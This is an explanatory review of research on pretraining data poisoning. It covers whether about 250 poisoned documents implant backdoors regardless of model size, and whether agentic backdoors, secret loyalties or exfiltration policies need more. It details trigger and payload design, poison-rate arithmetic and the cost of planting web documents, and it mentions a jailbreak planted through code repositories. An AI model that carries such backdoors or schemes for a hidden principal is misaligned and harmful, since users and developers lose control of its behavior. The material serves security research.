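# Whether a Fixed Number of Poisoned Documents Is Enough for Complex Behaviors and Larger Language Models

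## Poison counts, poison rates and backdoors

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into a machine learning model's training data. Language models are an obvious target because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, since a page posted in the right place may end up in the training data.

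For several years, researchers usually stated the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that a roughly fixed number of documents, about 250, planted a simple hidden behavior in models of very different sizes. The AI developer Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

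### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and different tokenizers split it differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a large model of that name, gives the model's training volume as about 12.5 trillion tokens, and as more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares. Token counts from different projects can therefore differ by a fifth or more for the same text.

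Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which ranges from millions to over a trillion, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most data. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over a corpus that, for current models, contains trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions and has not learned to refuse dangerous ones.

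Those habits come from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In preference training, they steer it toward answers that human raters or another model prefer. Reinforcement learning often adds an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs, and rewards the model for passing it.

An attacker is much more likely to get text into the pretraining corpus than into the post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check their post-training data by hand, whereas nobody can read a corpus of trillions of tokens. Developers filter pretraining text for duplicates and low quality, but these filters are unlikely to remove fluent English prose on an ordinary subject.

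### Backdoors and their measurement

Some poisoned data changes a model's behavior for every user. Zhang and colleagues trained models on invented dialogues that favored one product over its rival or got a fact of geography wrong, and the bias or error then showed up for any user who asked about the subject. A backdoor, by contrast, is a behavior implanted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The payload is what the model does when the trigger appears. In the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues tried to plant, the payload was to produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from the prompt, or comply with harmful requests.

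Like payloads, triggers vary. A fixed-string trigger is an exact sequence of characters. It can be a meaningless string that no ordinary user would type, or something common, such as the name of a famous person. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used a famous person's name. A semantic trigger depends on meaning or context, such as a topic or a date, whatever the exact wording.

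Backdoors are hard to find because a developer who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing unusual. For the same reason, a single score cannot describe one. Souly and colleagues report three, including for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears, in this case the switch to German. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without any trigger on which the model behaves normally, here by staying in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which it also behaves normally. A model that switched to German after any odd phrase would have a perfect ASR and could have perfect clean accuracy on ordinary text, but its near-trigger accuracy would be low because it had learned a much cruder rule than the attacker's.

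The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how researchers define success, and the definition differs between experiments. Gibberish, for instance, has no natural yes-or-no test, so researchers use perplexity, a number that rises as a text becomes less predictable to a language model. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100 under a separate judge model, which means, loosely, that the judge gave the average token a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues compared a model's output with and without the trigger and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success.

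The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, draw 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if at least one contains the payload. This measure suits an attacker who gets many tries, but a payload with an independent 1% chance of appearing in each response would score above 27%.

Some backdoor payloads, such as compliance with harmful requests, cannot be measured until post-training has taught the model to refuse. Before then, the model continues harmful text as readily as harmless text, so its compliance is not evidence of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching for their pretraining experiments largely because both are abnormal even before post-training.

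The threshold count is the smallest number of poisoned documents or examples needed to reliably implant a given behavior under stated training conditions. Whether an attack counts as reliable depends on a cut-off on some measure of success, so two teams using different measures can find different threshold counts for the same attack.

### Converting a count into a rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data. The poison rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data, which for pretraining usually means a share of the tokens:

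poison rate = (poison count × average tokens per poisoned document) ÷ tokens in the corpus

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, had a standard corpus of 12 billion tokens. The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of that corpus, or one token in about 29,000. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had a standard corpus of 260 billion tokens. The same 250 documents make up 0.00016% of that corpus, or one token in about 619,000, a rate almost 22 times lower.

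A count of poisoned documents doesn't reflect their length. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee getting one web page into a corpus could simply make the page longer, which would raise the poison rate but leave the count at one. A small count can also be a high rate. Wan and colleagues found that about 100 poisoned examples were enough to corrupt a model during instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. But the training set in their main experiments held only about 5,000 examples, so the poisoned ones made up roughly 2% of it, a far higher rate than anyone expects in a pretraining corpus.

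### Why corpus and model grow together

The corpora of 12 and 260 billion tokens follow a rule of thumb from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their problem was how to spend a fixed budget of computation. The arithmetic needed to train a model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a given C, a bigger model must make do with less text. The team trained over 400 models and fitted their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the formula

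L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, since language is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. With the product of N and D fixed, reducing one term increases the other, and the total is lowest somewhere in between. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as the product grows, the best split increases N and D in about equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on about twice the tokens.

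They tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computation on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers now call a model Chinchilla-optimal if it was trained at about that ratio. Other groups have since reproduced the proportional rule, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though one found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data.

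If every model gets 20 training tokens per parameter, doubling the model size also doubles the corpus, which halves the poisoning rate that a fixed number of poisoned documents represents. These changes could have opposite effects. More clean text might dilute the poison, but a larger model might need less of it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that larger models reach a given loss on fewer tokens, and in the experiments of Wan and colleagues the same 100 examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. If the threshold number of poisoned documents is the same for a small and a large Chinchilla-optimal model, it may be that neither corpus size nor model size matters, or that both do and their effects cancel over the range tested.

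Separating the effect of model size from that of corpus size requires departing from the standard 20 training tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the standard amount of text, changing the corpus size while keeping model size fixed. Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained five models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. This isolates model size only in part, because the smallest model saw about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, so the small models were much more thoroughly trained for their size. Such comparisons are limited by the computation they require. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of model size, so a run at 13 billion parameters needs about 470 times as much as a run at 600 million.

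Commercial developers often depart from the Chinchilla rule. A small model is cheap to run, so training one on far more text than the rule suggests can be worthwhile. Van Duijn and colleagues list Meta's LLaMA-3 8B as having 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, and the other with 284 billion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The larger has more than five times the parameters but was trained on almost the same amount of text. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token (49 billion and 13 billion here), so "model size" can mean either total or active parameters. A finding about Chinchilla-optimal models can't be applied to systems like these without knowing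 which of these quantities determined the result.

### The assumption of a fixed share

Before October 2025, most work on pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. This convention came from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which estimated how much of a web dataset an outsider could control, a quantity naturally expressed as a percentage. Many such datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains have expired and are for sale. The paper calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, for $60.

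Zhang and colleagues also measured poison as a share of the data in their training experiments, letting the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They justified this figure with an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on, so tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the whole. At 0.1%, three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. They also lowered the rate in tenfold steps for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%.

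However, all of those models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the rate or the amount mattered. For a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, an attack that needs 0.001% of the data would take 330 million poisoned tokens, while one that needs a fixed amount would still take one million.

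The gap is wider still at the usual budget of 0.1%. The table assumes poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens throughout.

| Corpus | Tokens | 250 documents as a poison rate | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-optimal, 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all model sizes | 100 billion | 0.00042% | about 59,500 |
| Chinchilla-optimal, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
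| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger model | 33 trillion | 0.0000013% | about 19.6 million |

Somebody would probably notice an attacker publishing nearly 20 million documents. Large models therefore looked comparatively safe under the assumption that poisoning requires a fixed share of the corpus, since the attacker's work would grow in proportion to the corpus. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the work stays the same, and a bigger corpus, gathered from more of the web, offers more places to insert them.

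Wan and colleagues had already set the attacker's budget as a number of examples, between 50 and 500, rather than a percentage, though for fine-tuning, where datasets are small. Hu and colleagues still use a percentage, capping the budget at 0.1% of a corpus that has 100 billion tokens for every model size. Percentages can be converted to counts, but a threshold measured on one corpus, in one model and for one payload does not show whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends on the amount of clean text, the size of the model, what the attacker wants the model to do, or all three.

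## The original experiments with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text and the size of the model while keeping the payload the same. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, in the largest study of pretraining poisoning up to October 2025. In a second experiment, which took less compute, they resumed the training of an existing model, used a different payload, and varied the density of poison in the training data.

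### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on corpora half and twice that size, with the same three poison counts, for a total of 24 combinations. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds. A seed sets the chance elements of a run, such as the model's starting parameters, so the spread among the three runs gives some idea of how much of a result is luck.

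The payload came from Zhang and colleagues, who called it a denial-of-service attack because it makes a model useless wherever the trigger appears. They suggested that a publisher could put the trigger in its web pages so that a chatbot retrieving them would produce no sensible answer. In Souly and colleagues' version, a poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and a long run of randomly chosen tokens.

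No model can predict the random tokens that follow the trigger, so the best it can do is spread its probability over a very large number of possible next tokens. Text sampled from such a flat distribution is gibberish. The model only has to learn that almost anything may follow one particular string.

The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so 250 is the number that must reach the training run. An attacker on the open web would have to publish more if the developer's filters removed some, and Zhang and colleagues note that perplexity filters may catch this kind of document.

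### How the team scored gibberish

For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity would be 40. The team took 300 excerpts of text that it had kept out of training and let each model continue them, once as they stood and once with the trigger added at the end. A model's score is its average perplexity with the trigger minus its average without it. In Anthropic's charts, continuations without the trigger have a perplexity of about 25 to 50 for the smallest model and under 30 for the two largest. An increase of 50, the cut-off for success, already means noticeably degraded text.

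This score is an average, so an increase of 50 could come from 300 slightly odd continuations, or from 30 wildly random ones and 270 normal ones. Every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended with an increase above 200, which makes the attack's success hard to dispute, but the score doesn't measure the attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked.

Perplexity can also rise for reasons unrelated to the poison. At the start of training, continuations from the 600-million-parameter model scored about 200 to 350 when the trigger was present, probably because an unfamiliar string disrupts a barely trained model. The scores then fell to between 50 and 100 before climbing again. The runs with 100 documents help to rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of this later climb, since their scores never rose again.

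### Results by model size and corpus size

At every model size and on every corpus, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 or 500. The table gives the range of conditions and the approximate point, read from Anthropic's charts, at which the models began to produce gibberish.

| Parameters | Corpus sizes tested (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the standard corpus | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity climbed |
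|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion | 0.0035% | about 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion | 0.001% | about 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | from about 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | from about 100–125 |

These results show that, for this payload, the attack does not require poisoning a fixed share of the corpus. Attacking the smallest model took more than 100 poisoned documents and at most 250. If the required share were fixed, attacking the 13-billion-parameter model, whose corpus was almost 22 times as large, would have taken between 2,200 and 5,400, but it took no more than 250.

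The experiments are weaker evidence that the threshold count is exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tested no count between 100 and 250, so the threshold could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing which attacks succeeded. They therefore call the number "near-constant".

The learning curves are more informative than the final outcomes. The team tested the models repeatedly during training and compared them after the same fraction of training. Halfway through a run with 250 poisoned documents, every model has trained on about 125 of them, but the smallest has processed 6 billion tokens and the largest 130 billion. With 500 documents, the four curves almost coincide. They stay near zero for the first 20 to 25% of training, then rise steeply together until about 55% of the way through. By the end, the smaller two models are only slightly ahead of the larger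 two.

With 250 documents, the curves spread out, and the 600-million-parameter model lagged behind the others. It began to produce gibberish only after about three quarters of its training and ended with a perplexity increase of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. If model size made any difference here, larger models needed slightly less poison. Zhang and colleagues similarly observed that their backdoor for repeating confidential prompts worked better in larger models, although they saw no clear effect of size on their other attacks.

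The curves also suggest why 100 documents failed. In the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 documents, so a run with only 100 ended just as the backdoor was about to form. For these two models, 150 documents might well have been enough, though that number might have been too few for the smallest model.

The runs on half and double corpora isolate the effect of clean text. In both the 600-million-parameter model, whose corpus grew from 6 to 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model, the climb came at about the same number of poisoned documents after the corpus was quadrupled. Over this range, extra clean text did little or nothing to dilute the poison. But a fourfold change is modest, and the team trained its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models only on the standard corpus, so for them corpus size increased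 only together with model size.

### A model that switches to German

The second experiment used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI also released checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at many points during training. Each checkpoint includes the internal state of the training procedure, so researchers can resume the original run from that point. Souly and colleagues used the halfway checkpoint of the model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved after 71,000 of its 143,000 batches. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each update to its parameters. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens.

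The payload was a switch from English to German. In each poisoned sequence, the team placed a fixed trigger string at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation. The researchers wanted to know whether their finding would hold for this more controlled change, which requires the model to continue coherently in another language, whereas gibberish only requires its predictions to break down.

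Resuming a training run takes far less compute than starting one, so Souly and colleagues could vary how they arranged the poison. They put poisoned sequences in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and these sequences made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. They report poison rates of 0.1% to 5%, but the settings they list would produce rates of 2% to 50%, and they don't explain the discrepancy. They also give the length of the resumed training as 100 batches in one place and 300 in another.

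Whichever figures are right, the pattern was the same as in the runs from scratch. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, even though the models with lower poison rates had read much more clean text by then. The formula the team later fitted to these results has no term for the amount of clean text. Even a poison rate of 0.1% is about 600 times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter run with 250 documents, so the Pythia runs tested how much the count matters at high poison rates, while the runs from scratch tested this at rates closer to what an attacker on the web could achieve.

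The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor when they filled a larger part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, as well as a certain number of poisoned examples. A half-poisoned batch contains 512 poisoned sequences and a batch with 10% poison about 102, but each produces only one update. If this explanation is correct, many of the extra examples in a denser batch do not help the model learn the backdoor.

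The exception probably matters little to an attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge corpus. With batches of Pythia's size, the 13-billion-parameter run would have had about 124,000 batches. Roughly one in every 500 would have contained one of the 250 poisoned documents, and almost none would have contained two. The number of poisoned documents would then be nearly the same as the number of poisoned updates, so the runs from scratch cannot show which of the two matters. They do show that the model kept what it had learned from one poisoned document until the next arrived, across long stretches of clean text that would be even longer in a larger corpus.

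The researchers also tested whether a model is harder to poison after it has trained on more clean text. They took copies of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on 10 batches of only poisoned documents. Pythia's original training made smaller updates near the end, so they used the same learning rate for all three copies to keep the updates equally large. Each copy reached a high attack success rate after four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

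Four fully poisoned batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The dense packing may explain much of the gap, but the payload, the model and the point in training also differ. The language-switching experiments therefore support the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed does not depend on the amount of clean text, but they give no reason to expect that number to be 250 for every payload.

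The backdoor was also well hidden. Clean accuracy did not fall at any of the three checkpoints. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat after the fully poisoned batches but recovered quickly once clean training resumed. To check for other damage, the team trained one copy of the model on five poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones. Its scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were within one percentage point of an unpoisoned copy's.

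### Why gibberish and German

Souly and colleagues write that the ideal payload would have been compliance with harmful requests. But such a backdoor cannot be distinguished from normal behavior before safety training, so the team would have had to finish every pretraining run and put each model through instruction and safety training before testing it. This would have produced only one result per run instead of learning curves, which are the main evidence that the backdoor forms after a similar number of documents regardless of model size.

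Anthropic says it avoided vulnerable code as a payload because researchers can measure it reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

A payload that is abnormal at every stage avoids the problem. The researchers sorted such payloads from earlier work by how much they change a model's output. They regarded most of them, including gibberish and repeating the prompt, as a simple collapse of the model's predictions. The exceptions were inserting vulnerabilities into code and implanting false beliefs, which require the model to produce specific, plausible content.

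The experiments included language switching to test a behavior beyond collapse that was still easy to score. A program can check whether a text is in German, and the result depends little on how capable the model is. Harmfulness scores depend more on capability, because a more capable model can give more useful harmful answers and so score higher even if the backdoor is no stronger. Using them to compare models of very different sizes would have confused the effect of the poison with the effect of general ability.

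This choice makes the measurements cleaner but limits the conclusions they support. Both payloads conspicuously change the form of the output. Neither requires the model to choose a harmful action, reason about a situation, or override a rule it learned in safety training. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the team found that the number of poisoned examples was also the main factor for harmful compliance, but those experiments started from models that had finished pretraining.

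### What the researchers left open

Souly and colleagues describe their payloads as "a narrow subset of backdoors" and ask whether more complex behaviors require more poison. Their example of a harder case is an agentic backdoor, which makes a model carry out malicious actions in a particular context. Anthropic's examples are backdooring code and bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder than making a model produce gibberish. The number of poisoned examples needed can be fixed without being small. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls planted by fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples.

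Their second open question is whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that follows. The main runs stopped at the end of pretraining, so the 72 models were never trained into assistants. In smaller tests, the backdoors weakened with further training, but the team did not put any model through realistic safety training. It says it has not demonstrated a complete attack, from poisoned web text to a deployed model. In the closest earlier work, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors producing gibberish survived post-training, while those producing compliance with harmful requests did not.

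The researchers' statements about scale vary in confidence. The paper's discussion section states that attacks become easier as models grow, and the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* presents the result as evidence against the percentage assumption. Anthropic is more cautious, and the data better support its position, at least for the largest commercial systems, because the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has more than 120 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments and more than 120 times as much training data.

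## Three answers to whether the count stays fixed

The threshold count is a function of at least four things:

n* = f(behavior, corpus size, model size, later training)

The behavior includes both the trigger and the payload, because a model has to learn when to act and what to do. Later training means whatever the developer does to the model between the last poisoned document and the test. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is an upper limit on eight values of this function, one for each pairing of model and corpus they tried. All eight are for the same behavior, producing gibberish after a fixed string, with no later training.

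The threshold is also not sharp, and an attacker's result near it depends partly on chance. In *SilentCall*, four fine-tuning runs on the same mix of data, with different random seeds, had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

### Two questions that people merge

A rough formula helps to keep the variables apart:

n* = K × D^u × N^(−v)

As before, D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. K is larger for behaviors that are harder to implant or that later training tends to erase. The exponent u measures how far clean text dilutes the poison. If u is 0, extra clean text makes no difference. If u is 1, doubling the corpus doubles the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, which is the old assumption of a fixed poisoned share. The exponent v measures how much less poison a larger model needs. The real function may not have this shape, but most claims about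 poisoning at scale amount to claims about K, u or v.

For Chinchilla-optimal models, D is 20 times N, so scale affects the count only through u − v. Souly and colleagues found thresholds between 100 and 250 at both ends of a 22-fold range of model sizes, which puts u − v between about −0.3 and 0.3. If the count were a fixed share of the training data, u − v would be 1. These results settle the question for gibberish within the range tested, but K is still unknown for every other behavior.

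K determines whether a complex behavior needs more poisoned documents than a simple one in the same model and corpus, while u and v determine whether that number rises with the size of the corpus or the model. These effects are independent, so a hidden tool call might need ten times as many documents as gibberish output and still need no more in a corpus of 30 trillion tokens than in one of 30 billion.

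The distinction between u and K is easily lost. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents as a key finding that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on the poisoning rate, citing the experiments with 250 documents. It adds that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, treats the result as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk. Both statements concern u, but a reader could still conclude that 250 documents are enough for any attack, which is a claim about K.

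The exponents might also differ between behaviors, and perhaps no number of documents is enough for some behaviors. Researchers disagree mostly about how seriously to take these possibilities.

### A small fixed count carries over

The most alarming answer is that a few hundred documents will still be enough as models grow and payloads become more dangerous. Souly and colleagues defend the claim about model growth, writing that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up" but easier. Two of the team, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, wrote in a summary of the work that attackers "may just need a small, fixed amount" of data.

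In theory, larger models learn more from each example, so v should be positive. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, which found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. They also reason that if clean text dilutes poison even slightly, a constant threshold must mean that larger models are easier to poison. But their own runs on enlarged corpora showed little or no dilution.

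Wherever researchers varied the clean data over a wide range, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. This held for gibberish and language switching in pretraining, and for the hidden tool calls in *SilentCall*. It also held for harmful compliance in fine-tuning, where Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples with little effect on success. The same result across four such different payloads is good evidence that u is close to 0 in general.

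The case for extending the result to sophisticated behaviors rests on what capable models can already do. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, distinguish a basic backdoor from a secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They attribute the difference mainly to the model's capability, not the method of attack, and suggest that the poisoning technique that produces a simple bias today could produce scheming in a more capable model. On this account, the poisoned documents direct abilities the model already has, so K need not rise much for more sophisticated behaviors. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) similarly counts the small data needs of backdoors among the "technical preconditions" for more sophisticated covert behavior, though a precondition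 may be far from sufficient.

Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful payload, a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command. It worked better in larger models, and they expect the vulnerability to be "at least as severe at production scale". But their highest success rates took about half a million poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer kind of trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Their results support a positive v for an agentic payload but make a K in the low hundreds look unlikely for that attack.

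### The behavior sets the count

A more moderate answer is that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the amount of clean text but does depend on the behavior. On this view, 250 is not a general threshold, and a complex behavior may require hundreds or thousands of examples.

*SilentCall* states this position most clearly. Across its 161 fine-tuning runs, attacks needed at least 750 poisoned examples to succeed, even where poisoned examples made up 49% of the training data, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is several times the threshold for gibberish.

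*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a paper about defense, gives a reason to expect such differences. A model that acquires a backdoor from poisoned data has learned a rule for telling triggers from other inputs, so the attacker has to supply at least as many examples as training needs to learn that rule, and harder rules need more. In Kaneko's fine-tuning experiments, the number of examples needed rose when the trigger required several strings together instead of one. When the trigger depended on secret arithmetic over a list of numbers, 10,000 examples were not enough. The models memorized most of the training cases but did no better than chance on new ones.

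Results on agent backdoors from other teams are loosely consistent with this pattern. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews one attack that used no more than 500 malicious examples and another that used 2,500 for each of its trigger patterns. Both attacks worked at these doses, but the minimum needed could be much lower.

The phrase "at any scale" is poorly supported. The *SilentCall* sweep used one small model, with 4 billion parameters, and small datasets whose clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181. A fine-tuning example is also a different unit from a pretraining document, so the gap between 250 and 750 reflects the stage of training as well as the payload. None of these studies varied the pretraining corpus while implanting a complex behavior.

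For a defender, this answer is only slightly more reassuring than the previous one. Requiring ten times as many documents makes the attack harder, but it doesn't protect large models more than small ones.

### The count grows, or no count is enough

The remaining answer is that scale does protect against the attacks that matter most, either because u − v is positive for complex or durable behaviors or because poison scattered across the web cannot implant them at all. Its supporters mostly express it as doubt about how far the original result extends.

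Banerjee and Aarne accept that a small number of documents can plant a basic backdoor in a model of any size. In a footnote, however, they call it unclear whether pretraining poison can instill sophisticated loyalties, which "may require precise behavioral modifications" that such an indirect method can hardly produce. They describe the attack as "spray and pray" because an outsider does not know which documents will survive filtering or how they will influence the model. In their own scenario of a successful attack, which leads a coding agent to insert subtle bugs into American software, foreign operatives first break into the developer's systems and study its data filters.

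Matsuoka makes the narrower point that the 250-document result does not by itself prove that an attacker could "install a complex exfiltration policy in a frontier model". An exfiltration policy is a rule for finding and sending out private data. Matsuoka also warns against dismissing such attacks as too difficult.

Two forum posts explain why a loyalty might be a different kind of target. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that in ordinary backdoor research, the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behavior during training. A loyal model would have to work out for itself what serves its principal, the person or group it secretly favors. *Reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization* explains that this is difficult to train because the attacker wants a disposition that works like a goal, but the training method teaches particular responses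 to particular inputs. Closing that gap takes examples diverse enough that matching patterns no longer works, and how many are needed "is an open question". The post also suggests that poisoning the written reasoning developers use to train newer models may make the task easier. The argument supports a large K, and perhaps an unreachable one for scattered web text, but does not show that the number rises with scale.

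The best evidence that the count rises comes from testing whether the effect survives later training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, implanted preferences between rival brands in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Ordinary instruction tuning then erased a larger share of the effect in the larger models, although the largest had seen 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Taken at face value, this means the amount of poison needed for a lasting preference grows faster than the corpus. But the models were very small, the preference had no trigger, and the effects left after tuning were only a few percentage points.

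Graf and colleagues also quantified the "spray and pray" problem for comments posted on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 72% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and filters then passed 5.5% of what remained. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Filtering therefore multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by a large factor, but in this calculation that factor does not grow with the size of the model.

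Web poisoning may also have reached a large commercial model already. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became training data for DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. This is evidence against a general claim that web poisoning fails, but it is little evidence about loyalties, and Banerjee and Aarne do not report how many documents were involved.

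### Where the answers part

Poisoned documents have to add more to a model for some behaviors than for others. A model that can write exploit code but normally refuses may need only a cue that lifts the refusal, so a small count is plausible. If the model cannot yet perform the behavior, the documents have to supply the ability as well as the cue.

The number of poisoned documents needed may also depend on how much information they must convey. Hu and colleagues' payload was one fixed command, which a model can memorize. Poisoned documents cannot spell out in advance the flaws that would suit each new codebase, and the team leaves open whether behaviors that go beyond a memorized string would last as well. The trigger may matter too, since recognizing one exact string is simpler than recognizing a topic or a combination of conditions.

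The number of steps in a behavior may separately affect how many poisoned documents it takes. An agent that steals a password has to find it, send it somewhere and leave the theft out of its report. The count could be much higher if poisoned examples must teach each step, but hardly higher if the agent already knows how to chain actions together.

Studies disagree about whether poisoning survives later training better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of what the poison had taught them, while Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor persisted more strongly through assistant and agent training in larger models. The first team implanted a general preference and the second a response to a trigger, which may explain the difference. Whether scale helps the attacker or the developer depends largely on which pattern is typical of dangerous behaviors.

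The last disagreement is about extrapolating to larger models. If the power law holds, the fastest growth consistent with the gibberish experiments would raise the number of documents needed from 250 to roughly 1,000 for a Chinchilla-optimal model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The pretraining studies described here do not provide thresholds for complex behaviors at two different scales, so no similar limit can be calculated for those behaviors.

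## Unlocking an ability the model has versus teaching a new one

A chat model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock was probably trained on many explanations of it. Explaining it is therefore a latent capability, something the model can do but normally doesn't, and the poisoned documents only have to connect a trigger to it.

This suggests the hypothesis that redirecting a latent capability takes few examples, perhaps tens, while teaching a new body of knowledge takes many thousands. In the formula for the threshold count, n* = K × D^u × N^(−v), the hypothesis concerns only how the payload affects K.

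### Hidden abilities and missing ones

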